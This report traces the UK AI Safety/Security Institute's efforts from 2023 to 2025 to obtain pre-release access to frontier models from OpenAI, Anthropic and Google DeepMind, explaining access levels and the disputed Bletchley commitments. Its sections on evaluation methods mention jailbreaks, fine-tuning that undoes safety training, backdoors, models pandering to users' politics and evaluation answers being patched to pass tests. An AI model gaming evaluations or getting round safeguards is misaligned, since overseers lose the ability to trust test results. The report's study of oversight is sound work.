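# UK government access agreements with American frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2025

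## Kinds of access to an AI model, and who sought it for Britain

Since 2023 the British government has tried to examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, before their developers release them. It has dealt mainly with OpenAI and Anthropic, which are American, and Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that all three had promised Britain early or priority access to their models. The government gave the job of testing them to a new body, the AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (AISI under either name). AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so it can examine only what each developer agrees to share. "Access" in such an agreement can mean anything from a chat window to a copy of the model itself.

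### From the public product to the weights

The lowest level of access is use of the public product after release, on the same terms as any customer. A tester can see how the model behaves in ordinary use, with all the training, filters and monitoring that stop it from helping with harmful requests, but not what it could do without these safeguards. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies also limit how many requests a customer may send, so a tester may get too few answers for a statistically sound result. Because this testing happens after release, customers already have access to any dangerous ability it finds.

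A programming interface, or API, lets the tester's own software send questions and collect answers, thousands at a time. The tester can also connect the model to tools or adjust settings such as how varied its answers are. A developer can open the API before release, which makes pre-deployment testing possible. Researchers call this black-box access because the tester sees the model's inputs and outputs but not what happens between them. A harmful answer proves that the model can give it, but even a thousand harmless answers are weak evidence of safety, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes such tests as unreliable for finding jailbreaks (wordings that get round the safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour). The tester also can't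 always tell whether a refusal came from the model itself or from a separate filter.

Logging-free access means that the developer promises not to record the tester's inputs. It doesn't let the tester see any more of the model. If the developer kept the inputs, they could be used to train a later model, whose score would then partly measure how well it remembered the test. Casper and colleagues warn of a cruder problem, in which a developer who knows the tests corrects the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The AI Safety Institute (2024) gave a similar reason for keeping its methods confidential, saying that people who knew them could manipulate the results.

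A helpful-only model is a version of an AI model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Testers can use it to measure what the model knows and can do, including on requests the ordinary version would refuse. These tests don't show how safe the released product is, so testers also need the ordinary version.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. The raw text of that reasoning can help a tester judge whether a model gave a poor answer because it lacked the knowledge or because it withheld it. The evidence is imperfect because, as Casper and colleagues note, language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match the process that produced them. Testers can also use signals from the safety filters, which are often separate programs, called classifiers, that screen each question and answer. Reading the filters' decisions lets a tester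 see which layer stopped a request and look for gaps between layers, while switching the filters off lets the tester study the model alone. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI gave AISI helpful-only variants and the written reasoning of a safety monitor in 2025.

Fine-tuning is further training on examples that the tester chooses. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Fine-tuning can therefore reveal abilities that safety training had hidden, and it shows what a customer who was also allowed to fine-tune the model could get it to do. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because good settings can take weeks or months to find and the tester may have trained the model badly.

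The fullest form of access is to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds them can run and alter the model without the developer. A tester with this white-box access can watch the model's internal values as it works and calculate which changes to an input would make it more likely to fail. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may pander to its user's politics. A black-box tester can only collect conversations and look for pandering. A white-box tester can also check whether a classifier can distinguish, from the internal values alone, users who call themselves conservative from those who call themselves liberal. If no classifier can, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to that difference. However, the methods for this kind of analysis are still immature, and a leak could harm the developer more than it would under any other form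 of access.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that a tester puts 100 hazardous questions about biology to a public model. It refuses 95 and answers five. The tester then puts the same 100 to the helpful-only version, which answers 80 correctly. (All these numbers are made up.)

The first result puts only loose limits on how many of the questions the model could answer correctly without safeguards. If *c* of the five answers were correct, that number could be anywhere from *c* to *c* + 95. Extrapolating from the five would not help, because they are not a random sample. The safeguards let those questions through, perhaps because they looked harmless. A much weaker model, whose helpful-only version answered ten questions correctly, could produce the same 95 refusals.

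The first result measures only the model's refusal to answer questions in that wording. Someone who found a jailbreak might get most of the 80 answers out of the public model. The two results together are far more useful than either alone, since they show how much knowledge the safeguards are holding back and therefore how much depends on the safeguards working. Even 80 is best read as a minimum, because better prompting or fine-tuning might raise it. It is also a score on a written test, and AISI cautions against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

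### What a test of the model does not reveal

Testing a single model reveals little about the company that developed it. According to Charnock and colleagues, a tester who sees the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word can sometimes work out details of its size and design. But testing will not show how much computing power the company spent on training, which unreleased models it has, how its staff use them internally, when it plans its next release or how fast it expects its systems to improve, all of which a government may also want to know.

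Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for background information about a model, including the code, training data, documentation and results of the developer's own tests. Charnock and colleagues sort similar material into training data, the set-up in which the model will run, internal evaluations and safety measures. Both lists cover only the model under test, not the company's next model or its release schedule.

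The gap matters for AISI in particular. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), its founding document from its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. A test in the weeks before release gives a few weeks' warning of one model. The same document acknowledged that developers had no clear channels for sharing information with government, and proposed setting up voluntary ones. AISI also needs some of this information before it can test anything, because it decides which models to test partly by how much computing power was used to train them.

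### How much access a sound evaluation needs

Developers have an interest in keeping access shallow, and some have argued that shallow access is enough. In 2021 Google, lobbying over the European Union's draft AI Act, claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues, who call that claim unsubstantiated, made the fullest case against it. A tester with the weights can do everything a black-box tester can, and much more. Black-box tests can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of queries can rule one out without further assumptions. Several of the most effective attacks on closed models at the time came from white-box work. Researchers built them on open models, whose weights they had, and then found that they also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Casper and colleagues also concluded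 that readers cannot interpret any published test result unless they know what access the tester had.

The obvious objection to deep access is that the weights could leak, which would expose a developer's trade secrets and might let anyone use a dangerous model. Casper and colleagues answer that developers could give deep access without handing over the weights. Testers could use an interface to run white-box methods on a model that stays on the developer's servers, or they could work on the developer's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. The interface is a form of "structured access", in which outsiders use a model through a controlled channel and the developer decides what the channel allows. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) traces this line of work to a 2022 paper by Toby Shevlane. Casper and colleagues admit that nobody has yet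 designed an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for rigorous work.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended black-box access on the grounds that it suits any model design, carries less risk than deeper access and lets auditors observe the system's actual behaviour. The paper concluded that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, and left open when an auditor needs more. That is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues wrote. The remaining disagreement is over how much access to give beyond the minimum, and the evidence on that is uneven. The case for helpful-only models and fine-tuning is strong, as the invented example shows. The case for access to the weights depends more on future progress, since the tools for reading a model's internals are unfinished and, as Casper and colleagues grant, some black-box attacks on language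 models already compete with white-box ones.

After its first year of testing, the AI Security Institute (AISI) set out the access it needed in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It asked for the helpful-only version of a model alongside the one intended for release, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and fine-tuning through an interface, but not for the weights. It also asked for technical discussions with the developer's staff, the results of the developer's internal tests, guarantees against logging, and enough time.

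The time allowed for testing matters about as much as the depth of access. AISI estimated that its lightest, fully automated tests took a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. It estimated several weeks for its most thorough work, which used expert testers and sometimes studies of human volunteers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, which by AISI's own estimates was enough time for the lightest tests and little else.

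Charnock and colleagues have since proposed three standard levels of access, so that developers and testers can specify which one they mean. The lowest combines black-box access with minimal information about the model. The middle level adds fine-tuning, a partial view of the internals and substantial information. The highest gives full access to the internals and comprehensive information. Most of AISI's list falls in the middle level. Terms are still not used consistently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues put ordinary fine-tuning a level lower.

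### The British bodies

The government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, Britain's first body for this work, in March 2023 and gave it £100 million in April. Testing was not its original role. *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the government's press release on the funding, said the money would go into infrastructure and public service procurement. The release also referred to "sovereign" national capabilities and broad adoption, both conditional on safety. Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, became chair.

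On 7 September 2023 ministers renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. They told the UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk. In a progress report of the same day, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its mission as building a research team inside government that could evaluate the most advanced models. It warned that AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework".

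Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, and the government published its founding document on 2 November, during the AI summit at Bletchley Park. The Taskforce's researchers formed its core and Hogarth stayed as chair, while the work on adopting AI in public services went back to DSIT. The government promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding as an annual sum for the rest of the decade, provided it was still needed. On 14 February 2025 the institute became the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute would concentrate on threats such as chemical weapons and cyber-attacks and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

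The institute's legal position stayed weak through all these changes. The technology secretary wrote to a House of Lords committee that the institute "is not a regulator itself" (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). It does not certify models as safe and takes no responsibility for decisions to release them. According to its founding document, its evaluations would "depend on access to frontier AI systems". The companies had pledged this access to the Taskforce, so the government could say only that it would seek the same for the institute. A year later the institute had tested 16 models and still had no basis in statute (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*), though ministers had by then promised legislation.

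A more recent case shows the practical effect of the lack of legal power. In September 2026 Anthropic, which had worked with AISI for years, released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* could not establish why. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

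### Access agreements and memoranda of understanding

Two kinds of document govern these relations, and press coverage easily confuses them. An access agreement is a contract or similar document that sets the terms on which a developer lets AISI use a model. It would naturally specify which version AISI receives, for how long, whether the developer may keep the inputs, and what AISI may publish. These agreements are usually private. A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a published statement of what two parties intend to do together. Britain signed separate MoUs with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025, none of them legally binding.

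An MoU need not be about testing. The government announced its agreement with Anthropic in the same press release as AISI's new name, but credited it to the Sovereign AI unit rather than AISI, and described it mainly as a way to improve public services and encourage growth. The MoUs that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed with AISI's US counterpart were closer to access agreements. They set up a framework for the US institute to receive major new models before and after release, as Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government* reported.

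Whether a developer has signed an MoU is therefore poor evidence of whether AISI has had access to a particular model. When asked which companies had given AISI their latest models before release, Narayan (2026), in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for DSIT that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested. Outsiders have to work out the terms of access from AISI's publications and from system cards, the reports that developers issue on a model's capabilities, risks and tests.

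## The promises of 2023: early access and testing before release

Sunak made two announcements about access in 2023. In June, he promised early or priority access in one sentence of a speech. In November, at the Bletchley Park summit, he said that a larger group of companies had agreed to work with governments on testing new models before release. The statement published with the November announcement was worded much more cautiously than Sunak's description of it.

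### A sentence in a speech

Opening London Tech Week on 12 June 2023, Sunak said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes" (*PM London Tech Week speech*, 2023). He said this would help to build better evaluations and show the systems' opportunities and risks. He then discussed the global summit on AI safety that Britain would host later that year.

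Sunak's phrase "early or priority access" did not guarantee that officials would see models before the public did. Lending officials a model a month before release would count as early access, but a company could also wait until release day, let officials send more requests than ordinary customers could, and fairly call that priority access. Britain's December 2025 memorandum with Google DeepMind used the word "priority" again. Sunak also didn't say which models he meant, or whether officials would get a chat window, an API or something deeper.

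Press reports differed on who would receive access. New Statesman's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* (2023) reported that the companies would open their models to "UK researchers", and Tech Monitor expected some of the work on risk to go to British academic institutions. Engadget's *Google, OpenAI will share AI models with the UK government* named the government as the recipient, and cautioned that officials might not get complete access to the models or their underlying code. A week after the speech, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) still could not establish what the companies had pledged to share. It also warned that companies working this closely with the government, one that had no AI law, might shape the government's approach to safety to suit themselves.

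The companies' own statements would be better evidence than Sunak's, but few are on record from that week. Tech Monitor asked all three companies how the access would work, and only Anthropic replied, saying it supported Sunak's work on research and safety and looked forward to "collaborating with this effort and others like it". Anthropic didn't describe any access or deny having promised it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, appeared on stage with Sunak at the conference. In the remarks Tech Monitor reported, he talked about studying risks so that governments could set guardrails, but didn't mention giving anyone access to his company's models.

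In the week of the speech, the policy researchers Mulani and Whittlestone wrote in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that the government had been promised early access but that the pledge "has yet to be operationalised". They doubted that early access alone would give the government enough warning of what was coming. They proposed a voluntary scheme in which companies would report on any new model above a certain level of computing power or general ability. Companies would ideally submit the first report at least a month before training began and another at least a month before release. Each report would cover the computing power, chips, training time and results of the company's own tests for dangerous abilities.

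Mulani and Whittlestone treated direct access to the finished model as a useful extra. They argued that officials could not learn some of these facts by using a model, and that the government did not yet have the expertise to run some of the tests itself. Their scheme shows that a voluntary promise could have specified dates, models and contents, but Sunak's specified none of these.

### Negotiating the terms

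The Frontier AI Taskforce then had to turn Sunak's statement into a working arrangement, and its account of the promise kept changing. In the first progress report, on 7 September, its chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote that the companies had committed to "deep model access", though Sunak had not mentioned depth. The Taskforce wanted its researchers to have the same resources as they would have at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI, with no constraint on their ability to evaluate models.

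On 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report described the June commitment as "early and deeper access", dropping the words "or priority". Hogarth also wrote that his team had been working with the companies since June "to secure" this access, which implies that the team did not yet have all of it. He opened the report with a list of the Taskforce's achievements in the previous seven weeks, which included new staff, new partner organisations and help in setting up a supercomputer, but not model access.

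Press reports from the autumn help explain the delay. In late September the Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that officials were negotiating to examine the internal workings of the companies' large language models, the systems behind chatbots. No law required the developers to share anything, and according to Bloomberg Law's summary of that report, *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies' Technology* (2023), they worried about exposing trade secrets and attracting cyber-attacks.

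Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit*, another account of the same report, added that the companies and the government had not settled the extent or technical details of access in June. They had since discussed sharing model weights. An Anthropic spokesperson said this would have "significant security implications" and that the company was instead exploring API access to see whether that could work for both sides. A person close to the talks said, "There is no button these companies can just press to make it happen," and denied that the companies were being obstructive.

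That defence is convincing for weights, because a developer cannot take them back once they leak, but less so for API access. OpenAI and Anthropic already sold API access to their released models, so giving officials access to an unreleased one was a much smaller technical step. The difficulties with API access were more likely to be about timing, secrecy and what officials could do with their test results.

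The fullest public account of the talks came from Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. On 8 November, two days before he left the post, Clifford gave evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee alongside Emran Mian, a director general at DSIT. The transcript is titled *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023).

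Clifford said that the three leading laboratories "had already agreed to give model access" to the Taskforce, which was then becoming AISI. In the same answer he said that officials had "started formally to agree access agreements" and were still negotiating them with all three companies. He called the agreements "hugely complex" because they touched on commercial secrets, intellectual property and security. Most likely, the companies had agreed in principle in June and the two sides were still working out the terms almost five months later.

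Some terms nevertheless seem to have been in place. Stephen Metcalfe, an MP on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked whether a model might learn from the government's tests and pass dangerous knowledge to someone else. Clifford replied that "in the agreements that we have" with the companies, AISI had logging-free access, which was meant to prevent this. He also told the committee that the government needed to test models in the form the public would use, and that the companies were already allowing this. He didn't explain how agreements could both exist and be under negotiation. Perhaps the parties had interim terms, or had settled the clause on logging before the rest.

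He also did not say whether officials were already using unreleased models. If they had only models already on sale, AISI's position was close to that of a paying customer with a promise of confidentiality.

Clifford's principle was that governments should be able to test a model in any way the public could use it. If a company planned to let customers fine-tune a model, officials would need to fine-tune it too. Clifford noted that OpenAI had announced easier fine-tuning that same week. If a company planned to publish the whole model for download, officials would need the whole model. He presented this as a minimum and thought that in many cases the companies themselves would say it did not go far enough.

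For a closed model such as GPT-4, the principle did not cover the helpful-only version, which the public never receives and which AISI would later request. Clifford also said that Britain was not asking for weights "at this stage", because it did not need them for the testing he had described. By November, the government was publicly seeking less than it had in September, when Hogarth wrote of deep access and researchers without constraints. Clifford was now describing roughly the access a customer would get, with better confidentiality.

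The committee heard little about what the access had produced. Clifford described one demonstration officials gave at the summit, in which a model gave less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class. He did not name the model, and a tester could have found the effect with a publicly available product. Mian said that much of the work shown at Bletchley had not been peer reviewed and that AISI was not yet fully operational.

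### The Bletchley Park statement

The Bletchley summit produced two documents. On 1 November, 28 countries, including China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement about the risks of AI. A smaller meeting the next day produced the document on testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). It is subtitled "Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes", which means that the British chair was recording what the meeting had concluded.

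Ten countries and the European Union took part in that meeting. The statement lists ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Clifford counted nine, apparently because he treated Google and Google DeepMind as one. He said the organisers had invited the seven companies that had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and had added Mistral, a French developer of open models, and xAI, Elon Musk's company. The organisers deliberately left China out. Clifford called the testing "quite intrusive" and said they had never thought it appropriate to discuss it with China, whose AI companies did not serve customers in the West.

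The participants "recognised the importance of bringing together governments and actors developing AI" to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. They acknowledged that developers have a responsibility to devise and carry out safety tests, and that governments have an increasing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for frontier models. Such tests should look for dangerous abilities, especially those relevant to national security and public safety, and should take place both before and after release. Governments also planned to invest in their own testing capacity and to share results with other countries where the model would be in use, if they could do so safely.

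Most of the specific plans in the statement are for governments to carry out. Britain undertook to build AISI's evaluation process in time for the models due in 2024. The statement does not oblige any company to give anyone a model, and it does not contain the word "access". The companies came closest to a commitment at the end, where all the participants expressed a "shared ambition" to work together to put the session's outcomes into practice.

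The passage on external tests creates a further difficulty for Britain, because each government's role covers models "developed within their countries". OpenAI and Anthropic develop theirs in the United States, so on a plain reading the US government had the main responsibility for ensuring that they were tested. The statement allows governments to collaborate "as appropriate" and preserves the right of a country where a model is in use to protect its citizens, but neither provision gives Britain a claim to see an American model before release. Under this wording, Britain's strongest case was for testing Google DeepMind's models, because the company has its headquarters in London.

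In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) gave a firmer account, saying that governments and companies had reached a "landmark agreement" and would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". He said the partnership rested on a set of principles, which is a fair description of the document. But he also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". The published statement contains no such commitment, so any agreement to it must have been made elsewhere.

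Other official descriptions varied in strength. On the web page introducing the statement, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK government wrote that the participants had agreed to collaborate on testing, whereas the statement says they recognised the importance of doing so. In a press release, the UK government (2023) announced a "ground-breaking plan" and quoted Sunak on a "historic agreement", but the body of the release was closer to the statement's wording and said that both sides had recognised their role in testing.

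The same release quoted two company heads in support. Hassabis said he was excited to see Britain launch AISI, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed it and looked forward to "partnering closely", but neither mentioned giving it models. Some of the governments were restrained too. Germany was "interestedly taking notice" of the new institute, and Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, warned that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

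Clifford went further than Sunak when he described the agreement to MPs six days later. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that all nine companies had agreed to work with governments, including their national security bodies, to test the next generation of models for the most extreme risks before releasing them. He wanted this because private companies did not know enough about the worst biological and cyber threats to test for them properly, and because they would be under growing pressure to hurry. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious competitor, he said, but in 2024 each month of testing would delay sales to consumers by a month.

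The second reason also casts doubt on a voluntary agreement, since a company in a hurry to release a model would be equally tempted to skip the government's tests. Dawn Butler, another MP on the committee, pressed Clifford on how much the companies had conceded. He answered that the agreement was non-binding and "not a law", and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". He said the government's position was that they had entered into it in good faith. Later in the session he spoke of large corporations "having to give access to their models for safety testing", which is hard to reconcile with his earlier answer.

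The government had no law to fall back on if a company did walk away. The King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned legislation, had taken place the day before the hearing and contained no AI bill. Mian told the committee that there were no current plans for one, because ministers had seen no evidence that existing regulators lacked the powers they needed. That argument applied to bodies such as the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, but not to AISI, which was not a regulator. Mian said officials would stay close to the frontier companies and help to "keep the pressure on".

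### Whether the companies had made a commitment

When reports appeared in 2024 that companies were withholding access, people disagreed about whether the companies had ever committed to provide it. The documents from 2023 indicate that the three laboratories had promised some form of access, but they don't show that any company had promised to submit every new model to AISI before release.

The evidence that the companies made a commitment is mainly what ministers and officials said at the time. Sunak named three companies in public and used the word "committed". Hogarth repeated the claim in two published reports, and Clifford repeated it to a parliamentary committee. It would have been reckless of them to invent it, since any of the companies could have contradicted them. Anthropic could easily have done so when Tech Monitor asked how the access would work, but it expressed support instead.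 In the autumn, Anthropic also discussed whether an API would satisfy the British government, which it would have had little reason to do if it had promised nothing.

The companies arguably had a duty to correct any misunderstanding, because they must have known that officials believed they had made a promise, and they benefited from looking cooperative. But a company in the middle of a delicate negotiation has good reasons not to contradict a prime minister in public. Its silence is therefore weak evidence that it accepted every word of his account, and even weaker evidence that it accepted the stronger versions that came later.

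Sceptics argue first that the pledge had no stated terms. Sunak had an interest in making it sound substantial, since he said in the same speech that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. His wording was loose enough that a company could satisfy it without showing anyone an unreleased model. The Taskforce's later phrases, "deep model access" and "early and deeper access", would have ruled out some of the weakest readings. But those phrases are the government's description of the promise, and there is no sign that the companies approved them, so the companies cannot fairly be accused of breaking them.

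The sceptics have the better argument about Bletchley. Sunak and Clifford, who were both in a position to know what the companies had said in private, described an agreement to test models before release. Clifford's evidence would carry more weight if he had pointed to a private assurance. But when Butler asked him whether the developers had agreed to provide full access, he referred her to the published statement, saying that in it they agreed to provide access consistent with testing before release. The statement contains no such agreement. At most, it shows that the companies accepted, as a general principle, that outside tests should happen before release and that governments should see to it. A company that refused all outside testing would be acting against that principle, but a company could go to the American government and ignore the British one without doing so.

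The unpublished access agreements could change this assessment. If OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind later signed a contract to provide particular models by particular dates, that company had a real obligation, regardless of what Sunak had obtained in June. Clifford's evidence shows only that the parties were still negotiating on 8 November 2023. They had little time, because the Frontier AI Taskforce expected a handful of companies to finish training much more capable models in the first half of 2024, and Clifford thought the models would be released that summer. AISI announced in its next update, the *Third progress report*, that it had begun testing advanced systems before their release.

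## The 2024 reports that access fell short

In the four months after AISI's announcement, press reports cast doubt on how many developers were letting it test models before release, and a committee of MPs asked the government to name any that had refused. Ministers would not say which models AISI had tested.

### What developers wanted to know in February

When the AI Safety Institute published its third progress report on 5 February 2024, it had 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year.

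The same week, the Financial Times reported that developers were growing impatient. Gale (2024) summarised the story for China Daily in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*. Unnamed people familiar with the process said the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if AISI found a fault. They urged AISI to work faster and pointed out that no law obliged the companies to change or delay a product because of the test results.

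Both questions mattered commercially. AISI later estimated that its tests took from a few days to several weeks, a wide range for a company trying to set a launch date. A developer that did not know what would follow from a bad result also could not tell whether it was agreeing to a technical review or to something closer to a licence.

A government spokesperson told the Financial Times that testing was "already under way, working closely with developers". AISI would share its findings with developers "as appropriate", and the government would expect them to deal with any risks before launch. This partly answered the question about faults but left the one about time unanswered. The spokesperson also described access for pre-release testing as "one of the key agreements companies signed up to" at Bletchley Park, which is more than the published statement says. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, wrote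 more carefully on LinkedIn that companies had "agreed that governments should test their models before they are released", and that AISI was putting this into practice.

The story suggests that the two sides had still not settled basic procedures three months after the summit. It is weaker evidence that companies were refusing to cooperate, because Gale describes companies that had agreed to take part and were now asking about the terms. A company also has little reason to complain about slow tests unless it has submitted a model or expects to.

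On 9 February, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) answered some of the developers' questions by publishing its approach to evaluations. It planned to test whether models made it meaningfully easier for criminals and other hostile users to do harm. It also planned to test agents, which can plan and use tools such as web browsers with little supervision. A summary by techUK (2024), a trade body for technology companies, listed two further methods, red teaming, in which experts try to break a model's safeguards, and "human uplift" studies, which assess how far a model could help someone cause real harm. AISI would choose models by their estimated risk, taking into account how widely available each was likely to be and how much computing power was used to train it. Developers could now see roughly what AISI would look for and whether their next models were likely to be chosen.

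### The claim that only Google DeepMind had given access

On 17 April, Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, told the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, that leading developers were about to release more sophisticated models. He asked whether AISI had had access to them, "as was agreed at Bletchley Park", and whether developers had made the changes AISI requested.

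In Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024), Donelan replied that AISI was the first institute in the world to test models both before and after deployment, in line with the Bletchley agreement. She would not say which models it was testing because that was "highly commercially sensitive information". She said the government expected "relevant action" where AISI found risks. She did not say whether AISI had seen the models Clark was asking about, or whether any developer had changed a model at AISI's request. She could have disclosed the latter without identifying anyone.

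Two days later, Politico published an article headlined "Rishi Sunak struggles to implement his 'landmark' AI testing deal". Its main claim, as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee summarised it, was that only Google DeepMind had allowed AISI to test a model, Gemini, before release, while Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had "yet to grant access" to unreleased models.

If that was right, ten months after Sunak named three companies in June 2023, only one of them had let AISI test a model before release. Sunak had not named Meta in June, and its connection with the testing plan came from the Bletchley meeting.

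AISI's own account is consistent with Politico's. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, published in May 2024, Hogarth wrote that AISI had tested "a frontier model before it was deployed", as the chancellor had announced in that year's Budget. He mentioned one model and didn't name it, so the report doesn't confirm that it was Gemini. But if several developers had been submitting unreleased models by then, Hogarth would have had good reason to say so. Instead, he described "real engagement from the leading companies" and promised to share more in due course.

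Politico's claim became stronger as others repeated it. Its wording, "yet to grant access", allowed for the possibility that talks were still going on. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, said that the three companies had "failed to share" their models and that the reporting suggested the commitments had "fallen through". It cited Claude 3, a group of models Anthropic had released in March. *MPs on AI*, Rowe's later article on the committee's report for a security trade magazine, stated as fact that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models. Neither account adds independent evidence, since the newsletter relied on Politico's article and Rowe relied on the committee's report, which cited the same article.

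### The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism and AISI's May results

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of AI and data on society, published the fullest criticism of the voluntary system that spring. Its researchers had spent several months interviewing dozens of people who worked on AI evaluations or on safety in industries such as pharmaceuticals. The institute's *Safety first?* (2024) appeared on 17 May, a few days before a second international summit in Seoul. It said voluntary agreements were "fraying" and cited the reports that three of the four major developers had not provided access.

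The essay argued that AISI would be in a weak position even if a company cooperated fully. Access usually meant sending prompts through an API without seeing the training data, which made it hard to judge whether a model might have dangerous abilities that nobody had thought to test for. Small changes to a product could also override a model's safety features, so a company could sell a different version from the one it had shown AISI, a risk the essay called "bait-and-switch". AISI had no power to stop a release either way. The essay compared this to a drug trial in which the manufacturer sets the standards and the regulator can't refuse approval.

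It recommended laws that would compel companies to hand over models, training data and documentation, and would let AISI and other regulators block a release. It said Britain could make access a condition of doing business in a market of nearly 70 million people, though it called coordination with the United States and the European Union preferable. It noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and suggested a levy on the industry might be needed.

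The case for compulsory access is stronger than the case for a veto. A legal duty to give access would have stopped developers from letting talks drag on past a release date, which was the problem Politico described. But according to the essay, existing tests cannot establish whether a model is safe, because its safety depends so much on the product built from it and the people who use it. If so, AISI would often have lacked good grounds for blocking a release. The essay proposed that AISI work with regulators in each industry to test products in use, but this would take years to set up and would do little about the models due that summer.

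AISI's *Fourth progress report* came out three days later. It doesn't mention the essay, but parts of it read like a reply. Hogarth agreed that many risks come from how people use a model rather than from the model itself, and said AISI would start a programme on society's resilience to them. He disagreed about legislation. "Premature or excessively broad regulation can damage innovation", he wrote, and he set out the government's policy of first building up its ability to test models.

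AISI also published its first detailed results on 20 May. In April it had tested five language models that were already on public sale or otherwise available to the public. It did not name them. A copy of the results on Longterm Wiki, a reference website, lists four questions that AISI asked about the models:

- whether they could help someone carry out a cyber-attack
- whether they had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that could be put to harmful use
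- whether they could act as agents, carrying out sequences of actions in ways that people might find hard to control
- whether users could get round their safeguards

Several of the models showed expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology on AISI's private set of more than 600 questions written by specialists. The models struggled in some other areas. Hogarth reported that even basic jailbreaks could defeat their safeguards.

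Keeping the questions private was a sensible precaution, but withholding the models' names made the results much less useful to anyone outside government. Customers could not tell which product had the weakest safeguards, and no developer came under public pressure to improve its safeguards.

The exercise also did not settle the argument about access, because AISI could test a publicly available model without a special arrangement with the company.

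### The committee's questions and the government's response

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its report on the governance of AI on 28 May 2024. A general election was approaching, so the committee addressed its recommendations to whichever party won.

The committee's criticism of the access arrangements was conditional throughout. It was "concerned by suggestions" that AISI could not get unreleased models to test, which "if true" would undermine AISI's mission and its ability to increase public trust. The report's summary called the reported difficulties a major concern "if accurate". The committee said a refusal would contravene "the reported agreement" made at Bletchley, even though it had heard Matt Clifford, Sunak's summit representative, describe that agreement in person. Its caution was justified, because its only stated source for the claim that companies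 were withholding models was Politico.

The committee therefore asked the government to supply the missing facts. For the models AISI had tested before deployment, it wanted to know:

- which models they were
- what the tests involved and, in summary, what they found
- whether the developers changed anything as a result
- whether any developer declined to make a change that AISI had asked for

It also wanted a list of the models that AISI had been unable to access, with the reason in each case. It wanted the government to name any developer that had refused access and to give the developer's justification.

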